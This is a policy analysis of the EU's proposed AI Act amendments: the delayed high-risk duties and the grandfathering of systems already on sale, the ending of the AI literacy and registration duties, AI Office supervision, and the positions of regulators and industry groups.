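The Commission also settled an unclear point in the industry's favour by exempting every copy of a type and model once the first is on sale. EU product law normally applies to each unit separately. A toaster that goes on sale after a new safety rule takes effect has to meet that rule, even if the shop sold identical toasters the year before. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) calls the Commission's treatment of AI a significant divergence from the approach to hardware. The exemption is in a recital, which guides interpretation but isn't binding, and the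 adopted law repeats it almost word for word.

A change to a product can count as significant only if it comes after the December 2027 cut-off. Until then, a company can rework its product as often as it likes, provided the new version reaches the market before the cut-off.

Article 111 does not define how big a change must be to end the exemption, and the recital is slightly inconsistent. Under the recital, further copies stay exempt as long as the design "remains unchanged", but it is a "significant change" that ends the exemption. The article itself uses "significant", so small fixes should not end it.

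Recital 177 of the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which is roughly a change that the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. This definition fits exempt systems badly because they never had a conformity assessment and have no list of planned changes to compare with.

**Systems for public authorities.** The bill did not move their separate deadline of 2 August 2030, so welfare and police systems do not stay exempt for good. (Soares gives 31 December 2030, but the law has the August date.)

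The exemption can last a long time, though. If a welfare agency's scoring system goes on sale in October 2026, it would have to comply immediately under the old dates, but has until August 2030 under the new ones. That delay is almost four years, while headlines reported sixteen months.

Critics also expect companies to exploit the exemption. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of Parliament, told Soares that the timetable rewards companies for launching systems early, especially the riskiest ones, because those carry the most duties. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which researches lobbying, predicted that companies would race to market before late 2027. The incentive exists, but the original Act had the same clause with an earlier date. Neither critic named a company that was rushing. A company that does rush also can't significantly redesign its product without losing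 the exemption, which is a serious drawback in a fast-moving field.

### The same hiring tool under the old and new dates

Suppose that on 2 November 2026 a company starts selling a tool that ranks job applicants. That is three months after the old cut-off and thirteen months before the new one.

| Event | Old dates | New dates |
|---|---|---|
| Launch in November 2026 | Bias checks, documentation and conformity assessment come first | The Act requires none of these |
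| The tool helps to reject an applicant in January 2027 | The employer must tell her about the tool, and she can ask what part it played | No such duty or right under the Act |
| 2 December 2027 | No change | Duties start for new tools, but not for this one |
| Another employer buys the same version in 2029 | Both companies have duties | Both companies are exempt |
| The provider significantly redesigns the tool in 2029 | New conformity assessment | The exemption ends and all the duties apply |
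| A city council uses the tool, in a version made for public bodies | Duties from launch | Duties by 2 August 2030 |

If a competitor launches a nearly identical tool in January 2028, it has to do all the work that the first company skipped, even though the two products compete for the same customers. An applicant's rights then depend on which tool the employer bought. BEUC made a related complaint that the bill would undermine the efforts of businesses that had already worked towards compliance.

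A tool already on sale in June 2026 would be exempt under both the original and the delayed dates, so the delay makes no difference to it. This matters for the critics' more common complaint.

### Sixteen months without the safeguards

Most critics argued that people would go without protection for longer. Cyprus Mail's *EU to delay high-risk AI rules until 2027 after Big Tech pushback* (2025) lists biometric identification, utilities, job applications, exams, health services, creditworthiness and law enforcement among the affected areas. In April 2026, about forty groups warned again in Amnesty International's *Safeguard the AI Act* that the bill would leave people without "adequate and timely protection", citing AI in schools as an example.

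What people lose during the delay, and what still protects them, varies by area.

| Area | Safeguards on hold | Protections that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Bias testing before sale, notice to applicants, trained oversight, explanation of decisions | GDPR, equal treatment law, the ban on reading emotions at work |
| Credit | The same, plus the lender's assessment of the effect on fundamental rights | GDPR, discrimination law, the ban on some social scoring |
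| Welfare | The same, with the assessment done by the public body | GDPR, discrimination law, the ban on some social scoring |
| Policing | Accuracy and bias testing, trained oversight, assessment of the effect on fundamental rights | Data protection rules for police, the ban on predicting crimes from profiling alone |
| Medical devices | Requirements specific to AI | Device safety law |

Even without the delay, the safeguards would have arrived gradually from August 2026, as new systems replaced old ones. Under the original Article 111, a bank could have kept using a scoring system from 2025 without telling anyone, as long as the design stayed much the same. The delay therefore removes less protection in its first months than critics imply, since they tend to assume that everyone would have had the safeguards from the start. The loss grows with every new system that goes on sale during the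 gap, and it continues after the gap ends because the exemption covers those systems too.

Data protection law still covers a good deal during the delay. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that software which screens CVs and ranks candidates falls under Article 22 of the GDPR as well as the AI Act's high-risk rules. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. An employer may be able to avoid it by having a recruiter make a genuine final decision. The AI Act's notice duty is wider, since it also covers tools that only assist. The GDPR is also under revision, and EDRi objects that the data omnibus would allow wider use of automated decisions with fewer limits.

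Equality law applies whether a person or a program discriminates. But it mostly helps after the harm, and only if the applicant suspects something went wrong. The high-risk rules would have required the provider to look for bias before the first sale.

Product safety law stays fully in force for the systems in Annex I, so a medical device still has to pass its usual assessment. But product safety law does not cover everything that can go wrong with AI. The European Union acknowledges this in the recitals of the adopted law, which say that the high-risk requirements address risks such as bias and unpredictable model behaviour and complement the product rules "without duplicating them".

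The bans also remain, and they apply to old systems as well as new ones. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the duties for general-purpose models remain too. BEUC's worry that nobody will notice breaches of the bans is reasonable, but the postponed duty to inform people would not have helped much. An employer that secretly reads its employees' emotions is unlikely to tell them because another article requires it. Logs and documentation that an inspector can demand would help more, but the duties to keep them are also postponed.

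### How far the replies answer the critics

The simplest reply to the critics is that the omnibus delays the duties without removing them. ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* makes this argument about hiring software, noting that the omnibus "does not eliminate" the duties. That is true for tools released after December 2027, but the duties will apply to the tool released in November 2026 only if it is significantly redesigned.

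The European Commission's stronger reply was that technical standards were missing and national authorities were behind schedule. If companies have no agreed way to measure bias, some will do the work badly and others will only fill in the forms, and regulators will find it hard to tell the two apart. This fairly answers the complaint about sixteen lost months, because some of the lost protection would have existed only on paper, but it does not apply to the duties that need no technical standard.

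BEUC countered that the companies asking for a pause were mainly responsible for the slow work on standards. It cited an open letter that it had signed itself, which is thin evidence. The Commission's early request and the missed guidelines explain at least part of the slow progress.

Member states' lateness in naming national authorities is better documented. Hanane Taidi, who heads TIC Council, the association of testing and certification companies, told Armangau that many had missed the August 2025 deadline. Until the authorities exist, she said, the bodies that carry out outside assessments cannot get official approval and the system "cannot fully function". She had no obvious motive to exaggerate the difficulty, since her members earn money from such assessments and BEUC lists TIC Council among the opponents of a pause.

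Without an authority, a rejected applicant has no AI regulator to complain to. Most Annex III providers, however, assess their own systems and could have done so without waiting for approval. It is also uncomfortable that governments missed a legal deadline and then voted for a delay partly for that reason. The 127 organisations had responded to the same problem by asking for guidance and tools for companies and authorities instead of a change to the law.

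Missing standards and missing authorities are reasons to start the duties later, but they don't explain why a system from the months in between should never have to comply. Lawmakers could have moved the start of the duties and left the cut-off in Article 111 at August 2026, so that the tool from November 2026 would have had to comply by December 2027. Or they could have given such tools an extra year or two.

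The same article gives systems for public authorities until 2030 to comply and sets a fixed date by which generative AI systems already on sale must mark their output. It sets no such deadline for private hiring and credit tools. BEUC's *Next steps AI Omnibus* (2026), written for the trilogues, opposed the longer exemption outright.

The argument for exempting existing systems is that rebuilding their documentation and data checks is expensive, and that companies should be able to rely on the law as it stood when they launched. This is persuasive for a tool launched in 2023, but much less so for one launched in November 2026, whose maker had known the content of the rules for more than two years.

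The best answer to the exemption argument is that software rarely stays the same. A provider that replaces the model behind its hiring tool, or starts scoring video interviews as well as CVs, may well make a significant change and lose the exemption. For much modern AI, the exemption would probably last only until the next big redesign. Caroli allowed for this in her own example.

But the provider makes that judgment first, and it has a strong incentive to call an update minor. Some systems also change without being redesigned. Nannini and colleagues describe how the behaviour of some AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement, drifts while they run. They list the line between expected adaptation and substantial modification as an open compliance problem, and found that the AI Office had published no guidance on it as of early 2026. The reply is weakest for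 products that change slowly, such as a scoring formula that a bank may keep for years.

### How many systems are affected?

Neither side has estimated how many high-risk systems would become exempt. Soares quotes Vranken as saying that "a large part" of those on the market before December 2027 will never have to comply. The Commission's explanatory memorandum does estimate that the AI bill could save about €297 million to €433 million.

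The European Commission wrote in the same memorandum that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared" in an impact assessment. That is hard to accept, because it could have compared keeping the August 2026 cut-off with moving it. An assessment could at least have estimated a range for the number of extra exemptions, for example by asking providers how often they redesign their products.

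Exempt systems will also be hard to count later. Providers normally have to enter Annex III systems in the EU database, but that duty does not apply to exempt systems, so there will be no official list of them.

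## Which proposed changes went beyond the timetable?

Virkkunen defended the AI bill as a question of timing, and the delay drew most of the attention, but it is one of about thirty amendments. Some of the others change what companies must do or which authority checks on them. For example, the bill ends an AI literacy duty that companies had been under since February 2025. Kennedys described the whole set as "implementation sequencing and procedural adjustments", which is fair for most of the amendments but wrong for the AI literacy change and doubtful for a few more.

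The table lists the six changes that matter most. The last column shows which of the four checks each change affects: what must be done, by whom, from when, and who enforces it.

| Change | Old rule | Proposed rule | Check affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | Companies must ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it | The Commission and member states encourage companies to do so | What, and by whom |
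| Registration | A provider that judges its Annex III system not to be high-risk must still register it | No registration, but the provider keeps a written assessment | What |
| Sensitive data for bias checks | Providers of high-risk systems may use it if "strictly necessary" | Providers and deployers of any AI may use it if "necessary" | What, and by whom |
| Relief for smaller firms | Up to about 250 employees | Up to about 750 employees | What, for more firms |
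| Supervision | Mostly national authorities | The AI Office alone, for some systems | Who enforces |
| Marking AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 February 2027 for systems already on sale | From when |

The most useful outside review came from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. They adopted the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) on 20 January, two months after the proposal. It deals only with the AI bill, so its criticisms are separate from the dispute over cookies and the GDPR.

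### AI literacy

Article 4 of the Act, on staff training, applies whatever the level of risk. It covers a bank's credit-scoring team and a housing association whose staff use a chatbot to draft letters to tenants. Under the bill, governments and the Commission would "encourage" both organisations to train their staff, but ignoring that encouragement would not break any rule.

The Commission mainly argued that a single rule for every company does not work and that the cost falls hardest on small firms. Companies had also complained that nobody could tell them what a "sufficient level" of literacy was. Some evidence for that complaint comes from a September 2025 Commission survey of companies that had pledged to follow parts of the Act early. Of those that answered the question, 54% said the uncertainty had cost them extra money, even though they were already training staff. The survey received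 only 44 responses, nearly half of them from companies with more than 750 employees.

The Commission estimated that abolishing the duty would save companies €222.75 million a year. It assumed that the duty costs an average company up to €1,000 a year, a round number with little evidence to support it, and multiplied this by the roughly 222,750 EU companies that have at least ten employees and use AI. The estimated saving is the largest in the AI bill and makes up between half and three-quarters of the total the Commission expected.

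Guidance is the obvious remedy for a rule that is too vague. In its proposal, the European Commission listed twelve sets of AI Act guidelines it was preparing, but none was about AI literacy.

The Commission also pointed out that deployers of high-risk systems would still have to assign human oversight to trained people. But that duty is in Article 26, which the bill postpones. Between the end of the general duty and the start of the high-risk rules, the Act would not require any company to train its staff.

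The data protection authorities wanted to keep the duty, and said in a press release that any new task for governments should "complement, not replace" the responsibilities of the organisations that build and use AI (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). The Standing Committee of European Doctors also wanted companies to keep the duty, according to Niestadt, while two telecoms associations supported the change.

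This change is deregulation because it ends a binding duty on companies. In the Commission's defence, nobody has shown that anyone learned much because of the duty in its first nine months. But the Commission called the duty ineffective based on evidence about cost and confusion, without measuring what staff had learned.

### Registration, and the exam-marking tool

The bill would delete the original Act's requirement that providers register an Annex III system in the EU database even if they conclude that it is not high-risk. Annex III covers broad areas such as education and employment, so it includes some fairly harmless software. Article 6(3) therefore lets a provider conclude that its system is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares work for a person who then decides. The provider would still have to write down its reasoning before the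 system goes on sale.

Suppose a company sells a tool that reads students' exam essays and suggests a mark, which a teacher then confirms or changes. Assessing students is on the Annex III list, but the company decides that its tool only does preparatory work and poses no significant risk. That may be right, but if teachers accept the suggested mark nearly every time, the tool is in effect grading the essays, and the company has misjudged it.

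Under Annex VIII of the original Act, the database entry would give the company's name, the tool's purpose, the countries where it is on sale, the exemption the company relies on, and a short summary of its reasons.

| Who wants to know | Original Act | Commission's bill |
|---|---|---|
| A student or parent | Can look up the tool and read why the company considers it low-risk | Has no official source |
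| A school choosing a tool | Can compare the entry with the sales pitch | Relies on what the company discloses |
| The regulator | Can search for exam tools whose makers claim the exemption, then ask for the full assessments | Can ask for an assessment once it knows that the tool exists |

The Commission mainly argued that such systems pose no significant risk, so making providers register them is disproportionate. In its slides of 1 December, it added that registration is meant for high-risk systems and that other safeguards remain. Authorities can demand the written assessment, overrule the provider's classification under Article 80, and act on complaints under Article 85.

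Regulators can use these powers only once somebody notices the tool. The student probably won't complain, because the duty to tell people that AI helped make a decision about them covers only high-risk systems. Article 80 is also a weaker safeguard than it looks, since under the original Act, regulators are expected to use the EU database in these checks.

Registration costs companies very little. The European Commission estimated that it takes two and a half hours at €40 an hour, or €100 per company. It expected at most 1,485 companies to be affected, for a total of €148,500 a year across the EU. That is about 0.05% of the low-end estimate of the bill's savings. The Commission put the cost of documentation and information duties for a high-risk system at about €8,000. A company that wrongly claims the exemption saves that money and also avoids the other high-risk duties.

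The EDPB and EDPS objected most firmly to this change in their joint opinion, saying it would "significantly undermine accountability" and give providers a reason to claim exemptions they did not deserve. DLA Piper's *Navigating Simplification Without Sacrificing Safeguards* (2026) reports that they also called the administrative savings marginal. The Commission's own figures support that assessment.

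Civil society groups sent lawmakers a separate letter on registration in February 2026. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body that represents employers, unions and other groups, broadly supported the AI bill, including the link between the high-risk rules and the standards. But according to Niestadt, it objected to leaving classification entirely to the company, and wanted providers to register or notify the classification where necessary.

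Ending registration would save providers a form, but the public would lose the information on it, so the change fits "deregulation" better than "simplification". The harm would depend on how often providers misjudge their own tools. The Commission assumed, without citing a source, that at most 20% of the systems in question could claim the exemption. Ending registration would also make it harder to check this assumption.

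### Using sensitive data to look for bias

A company can check whether its hiring tool marks down applicants from an ethnic minority only if it knows, or can at least estimate, which applicants belong to one. The GDPR generally prohibits the use of "special categories of personal data", which include data on ethnicity, health and religion. But Article 10(5) of the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias.

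The bill would replace this with a new Article 4a. Deployers as well as providers could use the exception, it would cover every AI system and model, and the data would only have to be "necessary".

The European Commission argued that systems outside the high-risk list can discriminate. For instance, a program that decides who sees an advertisement for a flat may discriminate without being listed in Annex III. Denying its developer the data needed to test it properly for discrimination does not obviously help the people it disadvantages.

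The bill also keeps conditions on how companies use the data. A company would first have to establish that it could not correct the bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It would have to control and document access to the data, prevent other parties from accessing it, and delete it once the bias had been corrected or the retention period had ended. It would also have to record why it needed the data.

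In its slides for member states, the Commission said that the conditions and safeguards were unchanged and that only the scope was wider. On the same slide, it described the move from "strictly necessary" to "necessary" as an adjustment of terminology to match existing data protection law. But a lower threshold changes the conditions. A company could more easily argue that testing on real health records was "necessary" because it was more convenient or somewhat more accurate than the alternatives, although the requirement to try other data first would limit this.

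The data protection authorities recommended limiting the wider exception rather than rejecting it. They wanted it to apply only in defined situations where bias could do sufficiently serious harm. They also wanted to keep the strict necessity test, according to Mondaq's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on simplifying AI rule implementation*. The European doctors' committee agreed on strict necessity. Doctors have a use for unbiased diagnostic software, but they also have a duty to protect patient data.

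The timing is also odd, because Article 4a would apply before the duty to examine high-risk systems for bias. The article would be in Chapter I of the Act, which the bill does not postpone, while the duty is in a part that the bill postpones. For up to sixteen months, the maker of a hiring tool could use sensitive data to test for bias but would have no duty under the Act to run the test.

This change gives up some privacy in the hope of less discrimination, so neither "simplification" nor "deregulation" describes it well. Whether people end up better protected depends on facts that nobody had in November 2025: how many companies would use the permission, whether they would fix the bias they found, and how strictly regulators would read "necessary". The authorities' narrower version would have kept most of the benefit, because testing matters most where bias is serious.

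### Relief for companies that have outgrown "small"

The Act lets small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), roughly companies with fewer than 250 employees, use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and it sets lower maximum fines for them. The bill would extend both measures to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the SME category but have fewer than 750 employees. It would also let every SME run a simplified quality management system, which the Act allows only for microenterprises, the smallest firms.

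The European Commission argued that companies face a sudden jump in obligations when they outgrow SME status, although they still have much the same problems with paperwork. This concern is reasonable, because a firm's legal resources don't suddenly grow when it hires its 250th employee.

The bill would lower maximum fines for small mid-caps as well as reduce their paperwork. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For SMEs it is whichever is lower, and the bill would extend this to small mid-caps. For a company with 400 employees and a turnover of €100 million, the maximum would fall from €15 million to €3 million. The maximum affects how seriously a company takes the risk, even if regulators seldom impose it.

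BEUC objected to the extension, and the Commission itself gave a good argument against it. Member states had asked why the simplified quality management system was limited to SMEs. Part of the Commission's answer, given in its slides, was that a small company's system can be as risky as a large one's. That is true, since a CV-screening tool from a 400-person company can reject as many applicants as one from a multinational, but the argument applies just as much to the documentation and the fines.

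The European Commission's estimated saving is small, and its arithmetic seems wrong. It expected 1,250 small mid-caps to save €2,000 each, or €2.5 million a year in total. It started from 38,000 such companies, of which 41% use AI, and assumed that a third of those also develop AI and that about a tenth of the developers fall under the relevant requirements. Those figures give about 520 companies and a saving of roughly €1 million a year.

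A shorter form is simplification if it contains the facts a regulator needs. The Commission had not yet written the form, so nobody could judge whether it would. The lower maximum fine is deregulation, though on a small scale, because it weakens the penalty for breaking the same rules and saves no paperwork.

### A bigger role for the AI Office

The original Act already gave the AI Office a role in supervising AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company, and left most others to national authorities. The bill would make the AI Office "exclusively competent" for the first group and extend its supervision to AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). Systems in Annex I products, such as medical devices, would stay with the authorities that already supervise those products.

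Under this arrangement, a company that sells a chatbot built on its own model would deal with the AI Office. A start-up that builds a CV-screening tool on somebody else's model would still deal with a national authority, unless the tool was part of a very large platform.

The case for centralising is fairly good. These systems usually go on sale in all 27 member states at once, and governments compete with the private sector for the few people with the expertise to inspect them. Many member states had asked for the change. A company would also answer to one regulator instead of several.

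The quality of the supervision depends largely on staffing. The European Commission estimated that the AI Office would have to oversee at least 230 AI systems built on general-purpose models, up to 100 more embedded in platforms, and hundreds of smaller ones. It planned 50 posts for enforcement and warned that the number of systems could be much higher as AI agents spread. It estimated that national enforcement would take 117 posts, based on a rough assumption of ten people in each of ten countries and one in each of the other seventeen. Supervision in those seventeen countries would also have been weak with only one inspector each.

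The joint opinion asked for a clearer statement in the bill that the AI Office should not supervise AI that the EU's own institutions develop or use, because that is the EDPS's job. The bill says this only in its recitals, which are not binding. Adding one sentence to the proposed Article 75, which would be binding, would fix the problem.

Two other weaknesses in the European Commission's text would take more work to fix. The Commission would have to set out the AI Office's enforcement powers, including fines, in a separate act, but the bill set no deadline for it, so national authorities could have lost their role before the AI Office could fine anyone. The Commission would also check high-risk systems in this group that need an outside assessment before they go on the market, and then supervise them afterwards. It could delegate the checks to an approved assessment body but would remain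 responsible for them.

The Act requires national authorities to work independently, whereas the AI Office is part of the Commission, which promotes the use of AI and negotiates with trading partners. This does not mean the Office would be lenient, but a company or foreign government unhappy with an investigation could lobby the Commission.

This change counts as "simplification" if the AI Office gets enough staff and uses its powers. Otherwise, enforcement of the same duties would be weaker. The bill alone can't determine which will happen, and the staffing plan is only partly reassuring because the Commission meant to fill 15 of the 53 new posts, including three for a test programme, by moving existing staff.

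### Six more months for marking AI-generated content

Under Article 50(2), companies that provide AI for generating text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software, such as a social network's filters, can recognise it as artificial. People may not see the mark. The bill gives companies six extra months to comply for systems that were on sale before 2 August 2026.

The Commission's reason was that adding such marks to an existing product is technically difficult and expensive, as businesses had told it during the consultation. It wanted to avoid disrupting the market.

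The obvious objection to the exception for generators already on sale by August 2026 is that it covers almost all the ones people were using, so most AI-made images could go unmarked through the autumn. The cut-off is also a little arbitrary, since a generator launched on 1 August would get six months and one launched a day later would get none. Companies had also known about the duty since the Act became law in 2024.

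Still, the grace period is the mildest of the six changes. The separate duty on users of AI to disclose deepfakes keeps its original date. Unlike the grandfathering clause for private high-risk systems, the grace period ends on a fixed day for everyone, so no generator is permanently exempt. The change is a postponement rather than a simplification, because the work stays the same and becomes no easier to do. It also causes a temporary loss of protection, and how much that matters depends on whether platforms would have been ready to read the marks in August.

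### What the data protection authorities said about the delay

In their joint opinion, the EDPB and EDPS objected to the registration and literacy changes but supported the bill's aim of solving practical problems with the Act and making life easier for organisations. They welcomed an EU-level regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme where companies can test AI before selling it, because it could help smaller firms. But they wanted data protection authorities to supervise any use of personal data in the tests. They also asked for the EDPB to have an advisory role and to be an observer on the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the Act.

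The data protection authorities also supported a change to how bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, get documents about an AI system. The bill would send these bodies' requests through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products, so that companies do not have to answer the same question several times. The data protection authorities supported this on condition that the regulator acts as an administrative contact point and passes the requests on, and that their own independence and powers stay the same.

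Several of these recommendations would protect or extend the authorities' own role. Their objections to the registration and literacy changes are more persuasive, partly because the authorities had less to gain from making them.

They expressed "concerns" about delaying core rules while AI was developing so quickly, and asked lawmakers to keep the delay as short as possible. They also suggested keeping the original date for some duties, "such as transparency requirements". Most of the Act's separate transparency duties were not being delayed, so the suggestion makes most sense if it refers to duties within the high-risk rules, such as telling people that a system helped to make a decision about them.

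That delay would have been narrower than the Commission's and close to what BEUC asked for a few weeks later. The authorities did not ask lawmakers to reject the postponement altogether.

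## What did industry want, and did the proposal follow its demands?

The data protection authorities wanted a shorter and narrower delay than the Commission had proposed, while most business groups wanted a longer or more certain one. These groups disagreed on other points, sometimes sharply, and the delay left some businesses worse off.

### The chief executives' letter

On 3 July 2025, a group of European chief executives published an open letter to von der Leyen asking for a "two-year clock-stop" on the AI Act. The Sun's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* reports 46 signatories, including the heads of Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral. According to Verdict (2025), the EU AI Champions Initiative, which represents 110 companies, organised the letter. More than 30 founders and investors from European AI start-ups criticised the Act in a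 separate letter.

heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* quotes the executives' complaint about "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations". As Kroet (2025), in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*, reported, they wanted to pause the duties for general-purpose models, then a month away, as well as the high-risk duties. The first request mattered most to Mistral, which sells such models. An airline or a carmaker mostly just uses them.

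The Commission refused the two-year delay the next day, but in November it proposed a shorter one for the high-risk duties. A two-year delay would have moved the start date for Annex III systems to August 2028, eight months after the latest start date in the proposal, December 2027.

### How industry received the proposal

BusinessEurope, the employers' confederation, was the most enthusiastic. Its *Digital Omnibus proposals* (2025) quotes its director general, Markus Beyrer, as saying the package met "legitimate and long-standing demands from European business owners" and was not a case of "yielding to external pressure". AmCham EU, which speaks for American companies in Europe, called the new timeline and the stronger AI Office "tangible improvements". Its main complaint was about overlapping cybersecurity rules, which are unrelated to the AI bill.

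CCIA Europe, the Brussels arm of a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed "more realistic timelines" but wanted bolder changes. It also pointed out that an early decision by the Commission could leave companies only six to twelve months to comply.

That trigger was unpopular across industry. CCIA Europe's *Position Paper on the European Commission’s Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls it "complex and arbitrary" and asks for fixed dates. The German chambers of commerce, DIHK, thought the delay gave business what it had asked for but added legal uncertainty. The telecoms associations GSMA and Connect Europe also wanted simpler deadlines.

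Before the proposal, CCIA Europe and DIGITALEUROPE, another large technology association, had both asked the Commission to start the duties at least twelve months after the standards or other tools became available. The Commission tied the start date to the tools, but it allowed six months for Annex III systems instead of twelve and kept the power to decide when those six months began.

Industry groups also disagreed about other parts of the bill. CCIA Europe and the telecoms associations welcomed the end of the AI literacy duty. DIGITALEUROPE wanted to keep it, with a grace period until the high-risk rules started. It thought the duty was flexible and that many companies had already met it, and it feared that "encouragement" from the Commission and 27 governments would produce many uncoordinated guidance documents and codes. CCIA Europe supported central supervision by the AI Office but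 wanted companies to be able to choose a different body for their pre-market checks. DIGITALEUROPE wanted to move the Office out of the Commission because political pressure might affect the Office's decisions.

CCIA Europe wanted every company to get the simplified paperwork and lower maximum fines meant for smaller firms. It argued that risk depends on what a system does, not on the size of its maker. That premise is sound, but it is an equally good reason to withdraw the relief from smaller firms. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, CCIA Europe's request would cut the maximum fine for most high-risk breaches from €3 billion to €15 million.

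### Delay first, reform later

DIGITALEUROPE, which represents more than 56,000 businesses, from global technology companies to members of national trade associations, published its main position on the bill on 16 February 2026. Its press release, *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026), calls the postponement urgent but warns that adopting an "only lightly amended text" would be a historic mistake.

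DIGITALEUROPE expected lawmakers to pass the bill almost unchanged and then leave the Act's deeper problems unresolved for years. It reasoned that the delay would be useless unless it took effect before 2 August 2026, so lawmakers had a strong incentive to avoid any amendment that might slow the bill. In the previous parliamentary term, EU laws took about 20 months on average to pass, and the AI Act took 39.

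Its solution was to split the bill. Parliament and the Council would ask the Commission for a separate proposal containing only the delay, with December 2027 and August 2028 as default dates, and pass it by a fast procedure. They could then take their time over everything else. A month later, 48 industry associations pointed out a precedent in DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026). The Commission had proposed a separate delay to the EU's corporate sustainability rules in February 2025, and Parliament approved it on 3 April.

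CCIA Europe wanted a split only if the talks stalled. The Federation of German Industries (BDI) went further than either. BDI (2026) asked for a separate 24-month delay for all high-risk duties, with fines postponed for as long. It expected companies to depend on up to 35 harmonised standards and said that putting even one into practice usually takes at least a year.

DIGITALEUROPE had a long list of other demands. It supported ending registration for systems that providers judge not to be high-risk, but it also wanted to abolish registration for high-risk systems, along with the EU database. It wanted to remove regulators' access to source code and to replace the fundamental rights assessment with the data protection assessment that the GDPR already requires. It also wanted to move the exemption for every copy of a type and model from the recital into Article 111.

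Some of these requests rested on weak arguments. DIGITALEUROPE said a central database of sensitive AI uses would attract attackers. But it acknowledged in a footnote that entries for biometrics, policing and migration are confidential, and critical infrastructure has separate national registers. An attacker would probably gain little from learning that a company sells software for ranking CVs.

The plan to split the bill deserves more sympathy because it would have given Parliament time to examine the amendments properly, which critics of the missing impact assessment also wanted. But it would also have put the high-risk duties on hold while industry argued for weakening them. Critics had warned that a delay would be used this way, and one of the main lobby groups openly proposed it. The Commission did not split the bill.

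### Machines and medical devices

Manufacturers cared less about the date than about which law would apply to them. Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections. For products covered by Section A, such as machinery, toys, radio equipment and medical devices, the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, on top of the product law. For products covered by Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the requirements mostly do not apply until the EU writes them into the product law.

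For example, a factory robot might use AI to stop when a person comes too close. Under Section A, its maker has to meet both the EU's machinery rules and the AI Act. Under Section B, the maker follows the machinery rules and waits for the EU to add AI requirements to them.

The March statement asked to move products that already have their own safety laws from Section A to Section B. Carmakers, machine builders, the rail industry and MedTech Europe signed it. They complained of overlapping and possibly conflicting documentation and assessments. Article 43 of the Act folds the AI checks into the product's usual assessment, so the common phrase "double" assessment is an exaggeration. But DIGITALEUROPE fairly pointed out that the bodies doing those assessments also need approval under the AI Act, and that some are not equipped for it or don't want it.

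The Commission also helped the manufacturers. On 16 December 2025, four weeks after it proposed the AI bill, it proposed moving medical devices to Section B in a separate health package. Makers of machinery and radio equipment asked why the same reasoning did not apply to their products.

The associations' March statement cites two estimates of the initial cost of complying for a small or medium-sized company developing a high-risk system. One, €319,000, comes from the Commission's original impact assessment. The other, €600,000, includes certification and staff and comes from a study by the German AI Association, a lobby group for AI companies, and the General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of an investment firm. In May, DIGITALEUROPE presented up to €600,000 as the "duplicative" first-year cost that a typical small machine builder would save by moving to Section B. The March and May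 claims can both be true only if the entire cost of complying is duplicative.

Business was also divided on this. A day before the March statement, the German testing organisations TÜV-Verband and DEKRA joined AlgorithmWatch and other civil society groups in publishing an open letter, *Keine Fragmentierung der EU KI-Regulierung* (2026). They opposed the move to Section B because the EU would have to develop AI requirements separately for each product law, with no guarantee of when or whether it would. They noted that the rules for toys, radio equipment and pressure equipment contain no specific AI requirements, and that even the rules for machinery and medical devices leave out matters such as the quality of training data. Testing firms have a commercial interest in rules that require testing, but the gap they describe is easy to check against the product laws. That gap is the main reason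 to regard the demand for the move as deregulation, at least until the new requirements exist.

The machine builders' association VDMA was the least willing to compromise. During the trilogues it wrote that it would rather keep the original provisions than accept "a halfway solution" if lawmakers could not agree on a substantial simplification. This comment concerned the overlap between the AI Act and machinery law, and did not address the delay. The final agreement moved machinery to Section B of the Act's Annex I and left medical devices in Section A.

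### Companies that had prepared early

A delay helps companies that are behind on compliance, and it removes much of the reason other companies had for complying on time.

Bertuzzi (2026) reported in January, in *What the EU AI Act delay means for the industry*, that the proposal was slowing investment in compliance and unsettling a young profession of AI-governance specialists. Companies were moving resources elsewhere. A compliance officer hired to get a product ready by August 2026 has a harder time defending the budget once the date may move to December 2027.

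The March statement puts dedicated compliance staff at about €100,000 a year. At that rate, a company that had hired one person for the August deadline would pay about €133,000 over the sixteen months of the delay, while a competitor could wait to hire. If the competitor launched its product before December 2027, the grandfathering clause might mean it never had to do the same work. Nobody seems to have counted how many firms had hired early or what they lost.

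The money spent on early compliance isn't all wasted, because the duties will still apply to new products and some customers, such as banks and public bodies, may ask for evidence of bias testing even if the law doesn't require it. Experts told Bertuzzi that early movers gain an advantage and that companies may be better off preparing anyway. That is less encouraging for a start-up that spent much of its funding on documentation than for a firm that can afford to wait for the benefit.

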